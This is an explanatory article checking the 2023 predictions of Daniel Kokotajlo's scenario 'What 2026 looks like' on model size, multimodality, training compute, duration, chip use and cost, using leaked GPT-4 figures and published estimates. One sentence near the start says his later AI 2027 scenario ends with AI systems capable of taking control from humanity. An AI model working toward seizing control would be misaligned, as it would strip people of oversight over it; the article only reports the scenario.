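# The 2023 forecast in Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like": large multimodal models, training costs and the AI boom

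## What did the scenario say about 2023, and why is it still cited?

*What 2026 looks like* is a scenario of AI progress, with one entry for each year from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo posted it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, on 6 August 2021, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. He later joined OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and then founded the AI Futures Project. There he was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that culminates in AI systems capable of taking control from humanity.

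Kokotajlo's entry for 2023 gave figures for the size, cost and training time of the largest AI models. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and people now cite it largely as evidence about his judgment. The summary of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the newer scenario was informed in part by "previous forecasting successes". Readers deciding how seriously to take *AI 2027* therefore have a reason to check the older scenario.

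### How Kokotajlo wrote it

The scenario began as a contribution to a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete stories about how the future might go. Kokotajlo's method in *What 2026 looks like* was roughly to write a history of 2022, take it as given, write a history of 2023 that could follow from it, and repeat. He wanted an alternative to the usual abstract talk about AI timelines, and he distrusted stories whose authors choose the ending first and arrange events to reach it. He meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but the published part stops at 2026.

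The 2023 entry is conditional on the 2022 entry, and the probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a story makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%, although on average eight of them will. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his trajectory and offered it only as the most plausible one he could write at that level of detail. He told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, that it was never a prediction in the sense of confidence in every item. A single miss is therefore weak evidence against him, and it is more sensible to judge the forecast by how many claims came true and how far off the others were. He also said that critics who would hold the divergence against him should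 produce their own trajectory from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate.

### What the figures measure

The models are neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size. A training run is the single long computation that sets the parameters. Researchers measure a run's computing effort in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs.

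Kokotajlo's point of reference was GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2020. In the 2022 entry, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models of about that size that are multimodal, meaning they handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. The models in the 2023 entry are their successors.

Parameter counts are comparable only between models of similar design. A dense model uses all its parameters for every piece of text it processes. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so one with a trillion parameters that uses a hundred billion at a time does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense model with a hundred billion. Kokotajlo specified in the scenario's fourth footnote that he was counting only dense parameters. Otherwise, the forecast would have been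 out of date when he posted it, because Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had already reached 1.6 trillion parameters by January 2021.

### The claims about 2023

The short passage on models and money contains at least ten separately checkable claims. Several depend on a word that Kokotajlo did not define.

| | Claim about 2023 | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leading models are multimodal | Whether images are enough, or video and sound must be there too |
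| 2 | The biggest have about half a trillion parameters | Dense or total count |
| 3 | Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Which costs count, and at what price for the chips |
| 4 | Training takes a whole year | Whether the year means the computation alone or the whole project |
| 5 | Training absorbs a significant fraction of the chips made by Nvidia and others | What share is "significant" |
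| 6 | Going beyond this size looks hard | Whose opinion counts, and whether size means parameters or computing effort |
| 7 | Hype is extreme, with bitter disputes over whether the models have common sense | Mostly a matter of judgment |
| 8 | Venture capital pours into new startups | The year chosen for comparison |
| 9 | Most of the new apps do not work yet, though some do | What counts as working |
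| 10 | Revenue repays the training costs within about a year | Whether other expenses come off first |

In the entry, self-driving cars and drone delivery are also still out of reach, and almost half of the AI risk community expects some point of no return by 2030.

Claims 2 to 5 all come from one sentence and describe the same training run. The computation it required appears only in the 2024 entry, where Kokotajlo wrote that companies train nothing substantially bigger than before, "so" the largest run stands at about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. That figure must then also apply to 2023. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP, so the model he imagined for 2023 is less than three times as large as GPT-3 but takes about 160 times as much computation. For a dense model, computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so the remaining factor of about 55 would have to come from more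 training data. Kokotajlo was therefore forecasting much longer training on a moderately larger network, which helps explain the year-long run.

The scenario is not entirely consistent about model size. The largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet by the 2025 entry the models are "trillions of parameters big already". Rapid growth in 2025 could explain the difference, as could a switch to counting mixture-of-experts models, but Kokotajlo mentions neither.

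### Where the numbers came from

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been extrapolating trends from work by Ajeya Cotra. He did not build a quantitative model of his own. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had circulated a report in 2020 on when the computation for transformative AI would become affordable. The forecast depends on three trends: how much money developers are willing to spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much less computation a given result needs as algorithms improve.

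In a note in the 2025 entry of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected hardware prices to fall and algorithms to improve about 50% faster in the near term than Cotra forecast, and willingness to spend to be a little lower. In his story, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train a giant model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, and computation has become ten times cheaper. Training that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 therefore costs ten million in 2025.

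A comment under the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra's estimates of spending and computation per dollar were close. He found her estimate of algorithmic progress far too low, at 30% a year when the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7. Progress 1.5 times as fast gives about 7, not far from the tenfold gain in the scenario, while 200% a year gives more than 240. Kokotajlo's estimate was therefore better than Cotra's but still much too low. The error matters more for what a model could do at a given price than for the price of a training run in 2023, which depends on spending and hardware.

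### Rival forecasts from 2021

The comments under the original post include competing forecasts from the same month, which are a better basis for comparison than later impressions of what had been obvious. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, and later director of the Center for AI Safety, expected models with about 10 trillion dense parameters, twenty times Kokotajlo's figure. His forecast was very probably for 2023, because it appears in the same block of his comment as a prediction that Elon Musk would return to building safe advanced AI, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* gives 2023 as the year he predicted for Musk's return. Hendrycks was right about Musk, who launched the company xAI in July 2023.

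An even larger figure came from a rumour that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would have 32 trillion parameters. Neither figure was absurd at the time. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, and another jump of that size would have led to well over 10 trillion. Kokotajlo replied that he expected parameter growth to slow down, and his view held up better. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters, in a mixture-of-experts design that uses only some of them at a time.

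### How readers have graded it

Kokotajlo was among the first to assess his own forecast. Around the end of 2022, he added comments to *What 2026 looks like* saying that, judging by the reception of ChatGPT, his story about chatbots was roughly on trend. The 2022 entry had described GPT-3 as obsolete, and a reader objected that it hardly was yet. Kokotajlo defended the word because there was little reason left to use the original GPT-3, but he admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those available to the public, which put actual progress slightly behind the scenario at the start of 2023.

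*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a much fuller grading by a LessWrong user, followed in February 2025. It scored every meaningful prediction in the entries for 2022 to 2024 on correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (unambiguously wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (unambiguously right). Difficulty ran from 1 (what everyone already knew) to 5 (a prescient claim with no trend behind it). The scoring scheme came from a report by the research group Arb on the forecasts of famous futurists.

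| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row and last column are calculated from the yearly counts. The post's summary row lists 8 and 6 where the columns add up to 9 and 7, and a reader who noticed this error gave the total as 37, which is also wrong. The post reports an average correctness of 1.43, slightly higher than the average calculated from its table. It compares this with Isaac Asimov's average of 0.82 from the Arb report, but fairly cautions that Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

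These scores are one person's quick impressions. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relying mostly on intuition and an occasional web search, and changed several after hearing from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had not checked them all carefully. The evaluator had originally supported the figure of 5×10²⁵ FLOP by citing a model trained with 3.5×10²⁴, less than a tenth as much. After a reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3×10²⁵ and was a far better match, the evaluator changed the spreadsheet.

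The evaluation's "five out of ten" for 2023 does not measure how accurate the forecast about large models was. The evaluator graded the whole sentence about size, cost, training time and chips as one prediction. If the cost was right and the duration wrong, a single score of 0, 1 or 2 cannot record it, and "partly right" could stand for any mixture of hits and misses. Yet the evaluator's post also describes an attempt to automate the grading with OpenAI's o3-mini, and it lists the merging of size, duration and cost from this same sentence among the model's errors. The ten predictions for 2023 in the evaluation also differ from those in the list of claims above, since they include items such as a project by the AI safety community to automate the study of neural networks.

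Scott Alexander was far more emphatic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", then immediately named three exceptions: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than 2024, AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he forecast, and the expected wave of AI propaganda did not come. None of these concerns the 2023 entry. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and was introducing it to his readers, so his praise should count for less than an independent reviewer's.

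Collier, a self-described moderate by instinct, called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". On 2023, she credited Kokotajlo with foreseeing training costs of "$100 million-plus" and enough revenue to cover them. But he had written "hundreds of millions", so a run that cost a little over $100 million would count as a hit under her wording but not his. Kokotajlo was more reserved than his interviewer. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, conceded that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, and agreed that he had overestimated how fast new chip factories would open.

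The graders also sometimes disagree with one another. The 2025 evaluator counted the claim that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024 among the scenario's most impressive. Collier said it had partly failed, because some developers did train bigger models that year. The evaluator considered the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst misses, while a commenter considered it exactly right. The claims are worded so loosely that any overall score depends in good part on the grader's judgment.

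Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, accepted that the scenario was "surprisingly prescient" but asked what that proves. Thane suggested it may have been the default expectation of the few people who followed the field closely in 2021, and only looked bold to everyone else. Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him at the time that the post seemed about right. According to another reply in the thread, good forecasting normally means paying attention to the right things before others do, then extrapolating in a fairly basic way.

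Thane's doubt gives some reason not to treat the scenario as a feat of individual foresight. It also matters for *AI 2027*, because many more well-informed people now follow its subject. Kokotajlo himself considers *AI 2027* more speculative than the earlier scenario, because it follows ordinary trends for only about two years before an explosion in AI capabilities begins. But the 2021 comments are evidence against a settled insider view on the size of models, since Hendrycks knew the field well and his estimate was twenty times as high.

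## Were the models of 2023 as large and as multimodal as forecast?

### Images first, then video and sound

Kokotajlo was right that the biggest models of 2023 would be multimodal. The research group Epoch AI tracks how much computation goes into AI models, and the two largest models of 2023 in its database were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Both accept input other than text, but they differ in how many kinds of data they handle and how early in training their developers introduced that data.

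OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model takes text and images as input but produces only text. OpenAI did not begin offering image input in ChatGPT until late September.

GPT-4 also seems to have been a text model with image input added. According to leaked details summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), OpenAI trained the main model on about 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). It then reportedly attached a component for reading images and trained the result on about 2 trillion more. OpenAI's own exam results fit this account. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam both with and without vision, and vision raised its score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, only from 157 to 163.

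Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) describes training the model jointly on text, images, audio and video. The model reads video as a sequence of still frames and can produce images as well as text. This is much closer to what Kokotajlo described, although Google did not make Ultra, the largest version, available to the public until February 2024.

In the scenario, the GPT-3-sized models of 2022 are already trained on images, video and "maybe audio too". None of the four companies that Kokotajlo named had announced such a model by the end of that year. The closest was DeepMind's Flamingo, which handled images and video but had 80 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-3. Kokotajlo's forecast was too early for 2022 but right for 2023. It came true well before the end of the year if images are enough, and a few weeks before the end if video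 and sound are also required.

### Half a trillion parameters

The size of GPT-4 is harder to check because OpenAI withheld it, along with the hardware and the amount of computation, citing competition and safety. Outsiders rely on leaks. In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight networks with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same.

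In July, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, gave a fuller account and put the model at more than a trillion parameters. The detailed figures were for paying subscribers but soon leaked. According to The Decoder's report of the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, mostly in 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and each token passes through two experts. The two accounts disagree about the number of experts but agree almost exactly on the total. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chintala's reply suggests that insiders had been sharing the same information.

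Kokotajlo was counting only dense parameters, so the total of 1.8 trillion does not show that his figure was too low. The number of parameters at work on each token is a better comparison. Two experts have about 222 billion between them, and some further parameters serve every token. The leaked training figures allow a rough check. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or

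FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The reported 2.15×10²⁵ FLOP and 13 trillion tokens imply about 275 billion active parameters for GPT-4. Its total parameter count is 3.6 times the forecast, and its active count is a little over half the forecast. Neither is strictly a dense count, and the biggest model of early 2023 had a design that Kokotajlo had set aside.

His number was very accurate for dense models, but developers reached it early. In October 2021, two months after he posted the scenario, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a text model with 530 billion parameters. Google followed in April 2022 with PaLM, another text-only model, with 540 billion. Dense models then stopped growing, at least among those whose size is public. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion.

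One model from 2023, PaLM-E, was multimodal and almost exactly the forecast size. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) built it to control robots and answer questions about images. It had 562 billion parameters, and as far as they knew it was the largest vision-language model reported. They joined PaLM, a text model from the year before, to a vision network with 22 billion parameters and trained the combination further, so PaLM makes up about 96% of PaLM-E. But PaLM-E was a research project built from networks that Google had already trained, whereas Kokotajlo was describing a huge new training run.

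### Computation and data

Kokotajlo's model would have needed about 17 trillion tokens of training data, based on dividing the scenario's 5×10²⁵ FLOP by six times the model's half a trillion parameters. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens.

In 2021 this would have been an odd way to use the computation. Developers were then following a 2020 rule from OpenAI researchers, which put most of any extra computation into a larger network. For a tenfold increase in computation, it recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much data. For a training run with 160 times GPT-3's computation, the rule gives about 7 trillion parameters and little more than a trillion tokens. That makes Dan Hendrycks's rival forecast of 10 trillion parameters seem much less extreme.

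In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed that the rule was wrong. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and measured which combination gave the best predictions for a fixed amount of computation. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a model trained with ten times the computation should have about three times as many parameters and about three times as much data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, against 60% for Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which was more than seven times its size.

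| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3×10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 9×10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6×10²³ |
| Best use of data for 520 billion parameters, per Hoffmann and colleagues | 520 billion | 11 trillion | 21 | 3.4×10²⁵ |
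| Kokotajlo's model for 2023 | 500 billion | 17 trillion (implied) | 33 | 5×10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, main text training (leaked figures) | 275 billion active | 13 trillion | 47 | 2.15×10²⁵ |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters implied by Kokotajlo's two figures is therefore much closer to the Chinchilla result, published seven months after his post, than to common practice when he wrote. It is unclear whether he intended this, since he gave no token count and may never have worked out the ratio.

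Kokotajlo's figure of 5×10²⁵ FLOP is 2.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 (2.1×10²⁵) and equal to its estimate for Gemini Ultra. The exact match with Ultra is partly luck. Epoch rates both estimates as low-precision, and it based the one for Ultra partly on inferring computation from test scores, a method that missed by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose computation was known. The real figure for Ultra could easily be half or twice the estimate. Still, the largest training runs had grown roughly 70-fold to 160-fold since GPT-3, so an error by a factor of 2.4 is small in comparison. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* ranks the FLOP figure among the scenario's most impressive predictions, and Epoch's estimates support that part of its praise.

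Google has not published Ultra's size, but the Gemini Team wrote that they used Hoffmann and colleagues' method to choose the amount of training data for their largest models. If Ultra is dense and took 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train, Hoffmann and colleagues' projections imply about 630 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Ultra would then be close to Kokotajlo's model in size as well as computation. This inference rests on an uncertain estimate of Ultra's training computation, and it would not hold if Ultra used a mixture-of-experts design.

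### Did training take a year?

Kokotajlo clearly overestimated how long training would take, if the leaks are right. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's article that repeats them, puts GPT-4's training time at 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. OpenAI reportedly finished the training in August 2022, before the year he was forecasting had begun.

These numbers are at least consistent with one another. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision used for training, so 25,000 of them could perform about 6.4×10²⁵ in 95 days. The reported 2.15×10²⁵ is about a third of that, which is ordinary for a cluster that large, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for other chips. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 also starts from the hardware and duration, so it does not confirm the leak independently.

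The claim is more accurate if the year covers the whole project. GPT-4's training run would have started in spring 2022, about ten months before the release in March 2023, and the preparation would add more time. But *What 2026 looks like* gives the time the models take "to train", which plainly means the training itself, and GPT-4's took about a quarter of that time.

The extra computation in the forecast explains only part of the gap. At the same rate, OpenAI's 25,000 chips would have needed a little over seven months for 5×10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would have lasted a full year on about 15,000 A100s. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have underestimated how many chips a developer could use at once. Year-long runs did not become normal soon afterwards either. In its study of how far AI training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months, even after allowing for a trend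 towards longer ones. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who commits to a very long run risks finishing behind a competitor who started later.

### How much of the chip supply did one run take?

Kokotajlo wrote that training one of these models would absorb "a significant fraction of the chip output of NVIDIA etc." Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023. The cost of the whole cluster would equal about 5% of that year's data-centre sales. The chips make up roughly half the cost of such a cluster, so they would equal less than 3%.

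Whether 3% to 5% is "significant" is partly subjective. It is a lot for one customer to use on one product, but not enough to leave other buyers short. The chips were also free for other work after about three months. The scenario's own figures do not support a much larger share, since a year-long run of 5×10²⁵ FLOP needs fewer A100s than OpenAI reportedly used. Gemini Ultra used almost none of Nvidia's supply, because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs.

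Kokotajlo was right that AI would strain the supply of chips, and his entry for 2024 mentions a general shortage. The severe shortage of AI chips in 2023 came from many companies buying at once, both to train models and to run them for customers, and not from a single training run. GPT-4's training had ended months before, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled in the following financial year, to about $47.5 billion. Patel and Wong argued that running the models cost several times as much as training them.

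### Was it hard to go bigger?

The 2023 entry describes further scaling as "looking hard", with many capable people working on the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a very similar point at an MIT event in April 2023, saying he thought the era of ever larger models was ending and developers would improve them in other ways. He was talking mainly about parameter counts, and compared the interest in them to chipmakers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s.

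Patel and Wong explained that the speed of reading memory limits the practical size of dense models. The chips must read every parameter from memory to produce each token, so a larger model generates text more slowly however fast the chips can calculate. They estimated that a dense model with a trillion parameters could not reach about 33 tokens a second, a comfortable speed for a fast reader, even on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. They put the practical limit at around 300 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of this problem. Patel and Wong still expected the computation used for training to grow, with several companies training models on supercomputers worth more than $100 billion within a few years.

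Google's engineers had different problems. Ultra needed so many chips that they spread the training over several data centres, where hardware failures became common. They expected a fault to silently corrupt the training calculations every week or two. By recovering from failures faster, they still raised the share of time that the largest training job spent on useful work to 97%, from 85% for earlier models.

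The pause that Kokotajlo described seemed to arrive for about a year. Among models released in 2024, the highest figures in Epoch AI's list are 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, somewhat below its estimate for Gemini Ultra. The list has no figure for some important models, such as OpenAI's o1. It also dates models by release, and at least one much larger run had probably begun by the end of the year. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which took about 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, nine times Kokotajlo's figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), in whose data Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, gave a median projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest runs of 2026 have probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP, although their developers do not publish the numbers.

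## Did a training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars?

OpenAI has never published the cost of GPT-4, but Altman gave a lower limit at the MIT event in April 2023. Kundu reported in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that when Altman was asked about the rumoured figure of $100 million, he said GPT-4 had cost more than that. He did not elaborate, and nobody outside the company knows whether he was counting only the final training run or also the experiments and salaries behind it.

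His answer does not settle whether Kokotajlo was right, because "hundreds of millions" normally means at least $200 million, and "more than $100 million" could be $110 million or $400 million. Either way, Kokotajlo was forecasting a steep rise. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) cites an estimate by the cloud company Lambda that GPT-3 cost over $4.6 million to train. A $200 million run in 2023 would be more than forty times as expensive.

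### Three prices for the same computation

The best public estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, cited above for the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware. They estimate the cost of a training run in several ways, and for GPT-4 the highest estimate is twenty times the lowest.

Their preferred measure is the amortized cost, which is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus electricity. For GPT-4 this is about $40 million. The cloud-price cost is what the same computation would have cost at public rental prices. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, puts it at about $78 million, using estimates by the same Epoch AI team. The acquisition cost, the price of buying the whole cluster, is about $800 million.

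The acquisition cost is much higher because the buyer keeps the hardware after the training run and can train other models on it. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized cost for studying the economics of AI development over time and the acquisition cost for judging how much capital a newcomer would need.

The cloud price is easier to calculate. It is the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) multiplied by an hourly rate, though rates vary widely. Cottier and colleagues got quotes from several cloud providers and found that large customers could pay much less than the list price, so they normally used the rate for a three-year commitment. With the leaked figures for GPT-4's chips and training time, $78 million works out at about $1.37 per chip-hour, and the run would have cost $200 million only at about $3.50. Even the lower rate may be too high for OpenAI, which trained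 GPT-4 on the cloud service of Microsoft, its partner and largest investor.

### How the $40 million comes about

Cottier and colleagues calculate the hardware part of the amortized cost as

amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32.

The middle term converts chip-hours into chip-years, since a year has 8,760 hours. The last term is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. It is based on a trend in which a dollar buys about 38% more computation each year, which makes older chips worth less even if they still work perfectly.

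They do not list every input for GPT-4, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct with the leaked chip count and duration.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 A100s | Leaked |
| Training time | 95 days | Middle of the leaked range |
| Price of one A100 in 2020 | $15,000 | Sale price used by Cottier and colleagues |
| Rest of the server | × 1.66 | Their comparison of server and chip prices |
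| Network between servers | × 1.23 | Their assumption |
| Age of the hardware at the start | 1.75 years | Inferred from the chip's release and the end of training in August 2022 |
| Yearly loss of value | 32% | Their assumption |

With its share of the server and network, each chip costs about $30,600 new. The whole cluster then costs about $770 million, close to the published $800 million. By the time training started in about May 2022, the value per chip would have fallen to about $17,400. The run took 57 million chip-hours, or about 6,500 chip-years, so the hardware cost is

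6,500 × $17,400 × 0.32 ≈ $36 million.

Electricity adds about $3 million, assuming that each chip and its share of the server draw up to 0.8 kilowatts and that power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $39 million almost exactly matches the published estimate. The calculation shows how the method works, but it does not confirm the leak, because Cottier and colleagues probably started from similar figures.

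They give their amortized estimates for models trained on Nvidia-style chips a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. The rate at which the chips are assumed to lose value matters less. When they more than doubled it as an extreme test, costs rose by only 30% on average.

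They could check the method against real spending for only two models, both much smaller. According to Meta's training log, OPT-175B cost about $2 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million at cloud prices and $0.7 million amortized. They inferred that BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of researchers, cost about $1.2 million, between the amortized estimate of less than $1 million and the cloud estimate of about $2 million. Two cases are not many, but in both the developers seem to have paid more than the amortized estimate. That makes it easier to reconcile the $40 million estimate with Altman's answer.

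### Experiments and salaries

Before the final run, developers train smaller models to test their ideas, and some large runs fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, they put the amortized hardware cost of the whole project at $90 million.

They also estimated the cost of research staff for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff costs, including pay in company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and hardware made up 47% to 64%. If hardware's share for GPT-4 was in that range, $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million. The total is probably nearer the lower end, because the highest staff share was for Gemini Ultra, whose technical report lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. The staff estimates are rough.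 For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues had no record of anyone's hours and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model.

This total fits Altman's "more than" $100 million better than any estimate for the final run alone. He may well have meant the whole project, although a higher price from Microsoft could also explain his answer.

OpenAI's accounts give a rough upper limit on what it paid for GPT-4's computing in 2022. According to figures from Fortune quoted by Futurism, the company spent $416 million on computing and data that year, and GPT-4's final training run took place entirely within it. The $416 million also had to cover other models, OpenAI's products and data purchases, so the company must have paid considerably less than that for GPT-4's computing. A $200 million training run is possible but would have taken almost half of this spending.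 The cloud-price estimate of $78 million, about a fifth, leaves much more for everything else. If Microsoft supplied the computing at a discount, the accounts don't show what it was worth.

### Why Gemini Ultra is both cheaper and dearer

Gemini Ultra probably took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4, but Cottier and colleagues estimate its amortized cost at $30 million, a quarter less than GPT-4's. Using cloud prices, Stanford HAI estimates that Ultra cost $191 million, nearly two and a half times its figure for GPT-4.

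Google makes its own chips, so it does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. It also does not pay the margin it charges customers who rent those chips from Google Cloud. The cloud-price estimate includes that rental margin, while the amortized estimate is meant to reflect what the hardware cost Google.

But nobody outside Google knows what a TPU costs to make, and Google does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues therefore made two estimates for the TPU v4, the type they priced most recently. They got about $2,200 from the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia chip, and about $12,100 from the price of an Nvidia chip with similar performance. They took the geometric mean, about $5,200, which is roughly a third of the $15,000 they used for an A100. Ultra's amortized cost would rise to about $70 million with the higher estimate alone. Their 90% range for models trained on TPUs runs from a fifth of the central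 estimate to five times it, or $6 million to $150 million for Ultra.

### What price did Kokotajlo have in mind?

Kokotajlo did not say how he arrived at "hundreds of millions". But he based his computation prices on Cotra's, so a reader can roughly estimate what his imagined training run should have cost.

Cotra's published spreadsheet assumes that a dollar will buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, her model has this amount doubling every two and a half years, and allows for chips reaching only about a third of their maximum speed. That implies about 2.3×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023. The scenario's largest run, at 5×10²⁵ FLOP, would then cost

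5×10²⁵ ÷ 2.3×10¹⁷ ≈ $220 million

in 2020 dollars. With the faster, tenfold fall in prices between 2020 and 2025 that Kokotajlo assumed in *What 2026 looks like*, it would cost only about $130 million in 2023. However, a year-long run that finished in 2023 would have used a lot of computation at the higher prices of 2022. At those prices, the same calculation gives about $290 million with Cotra's trend and $200 million with his.

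These figures range from $130 million to $290 million, around the lower end of "hundreds of millions". The three numbers in the scenario are therefore reasonably consistent, and there is no reason to think Kokotajlo meant $500 million or more.

The calculation also helps to show that cloud price is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's claim than amortized cost. GPT-4's cloud-price cost corresponds to about 2.7×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and its amortized cost to about 5.3×10¹⁷. Cotra's assumption for 2023 is much closer to the cloud-price figure. If OpenAI had used exactly the scenario's computation to train a model on GPT-4's hardware, the amortized cost would have been only about $95 million. By that measure, Kokotajlo would have been wrong about the cost despite being exactly right about the computation.

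### The verdict under each measure

| What the estimate covers | Estimate | At least $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra's final run, amortized | $30 million | No |
| GPT-4's final run, amortized | $40 million | No |
| GPT-4's final run, cloud price | $78 million | No |
| GPT-4's whole development, amortized, with staff | $140–190 million | Not quite |
| Gemini Ultra's final run, cloud price | $191 million | Not quite |
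| GPT-4's whole development, cloud price, with staff | Slightly over $200 million | Barely |
| GPT-4's cluster, bought outright | $800 million | Yes |

The second-to-last estimate assumes that experiments raised GPT-4's cloud-price cost by the median factor of 2.2 and that staff added about $40 million, the low end of what the published shares imply.

The acquisition cost makes the forecast look right, but it fits the wording poorly. Kokotajlo wrote about what the models cost "to train", and he expected their revenue to repay that cost within about a year. A cluster can be used to train several more models, so its full price is not the cost of training one. The whole-development estimates are a little closer to his wording, though "to train" still suggests the training run itself.

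At cloud prices, Kokotajlo's forecast was very close for Gemini Ultra and about 2.5 times too high for GPT-4. Most of the GPT-4 error comes from the amount of computation rather than its price, since OpenAI used less than half of what he expected. The claim was a near miss for the year as a whole because Google didn't announce Ultra until December. Collier counted it as met under her looser wording, "$100 million-plus", which is almost exactly what Altman had confirmed.

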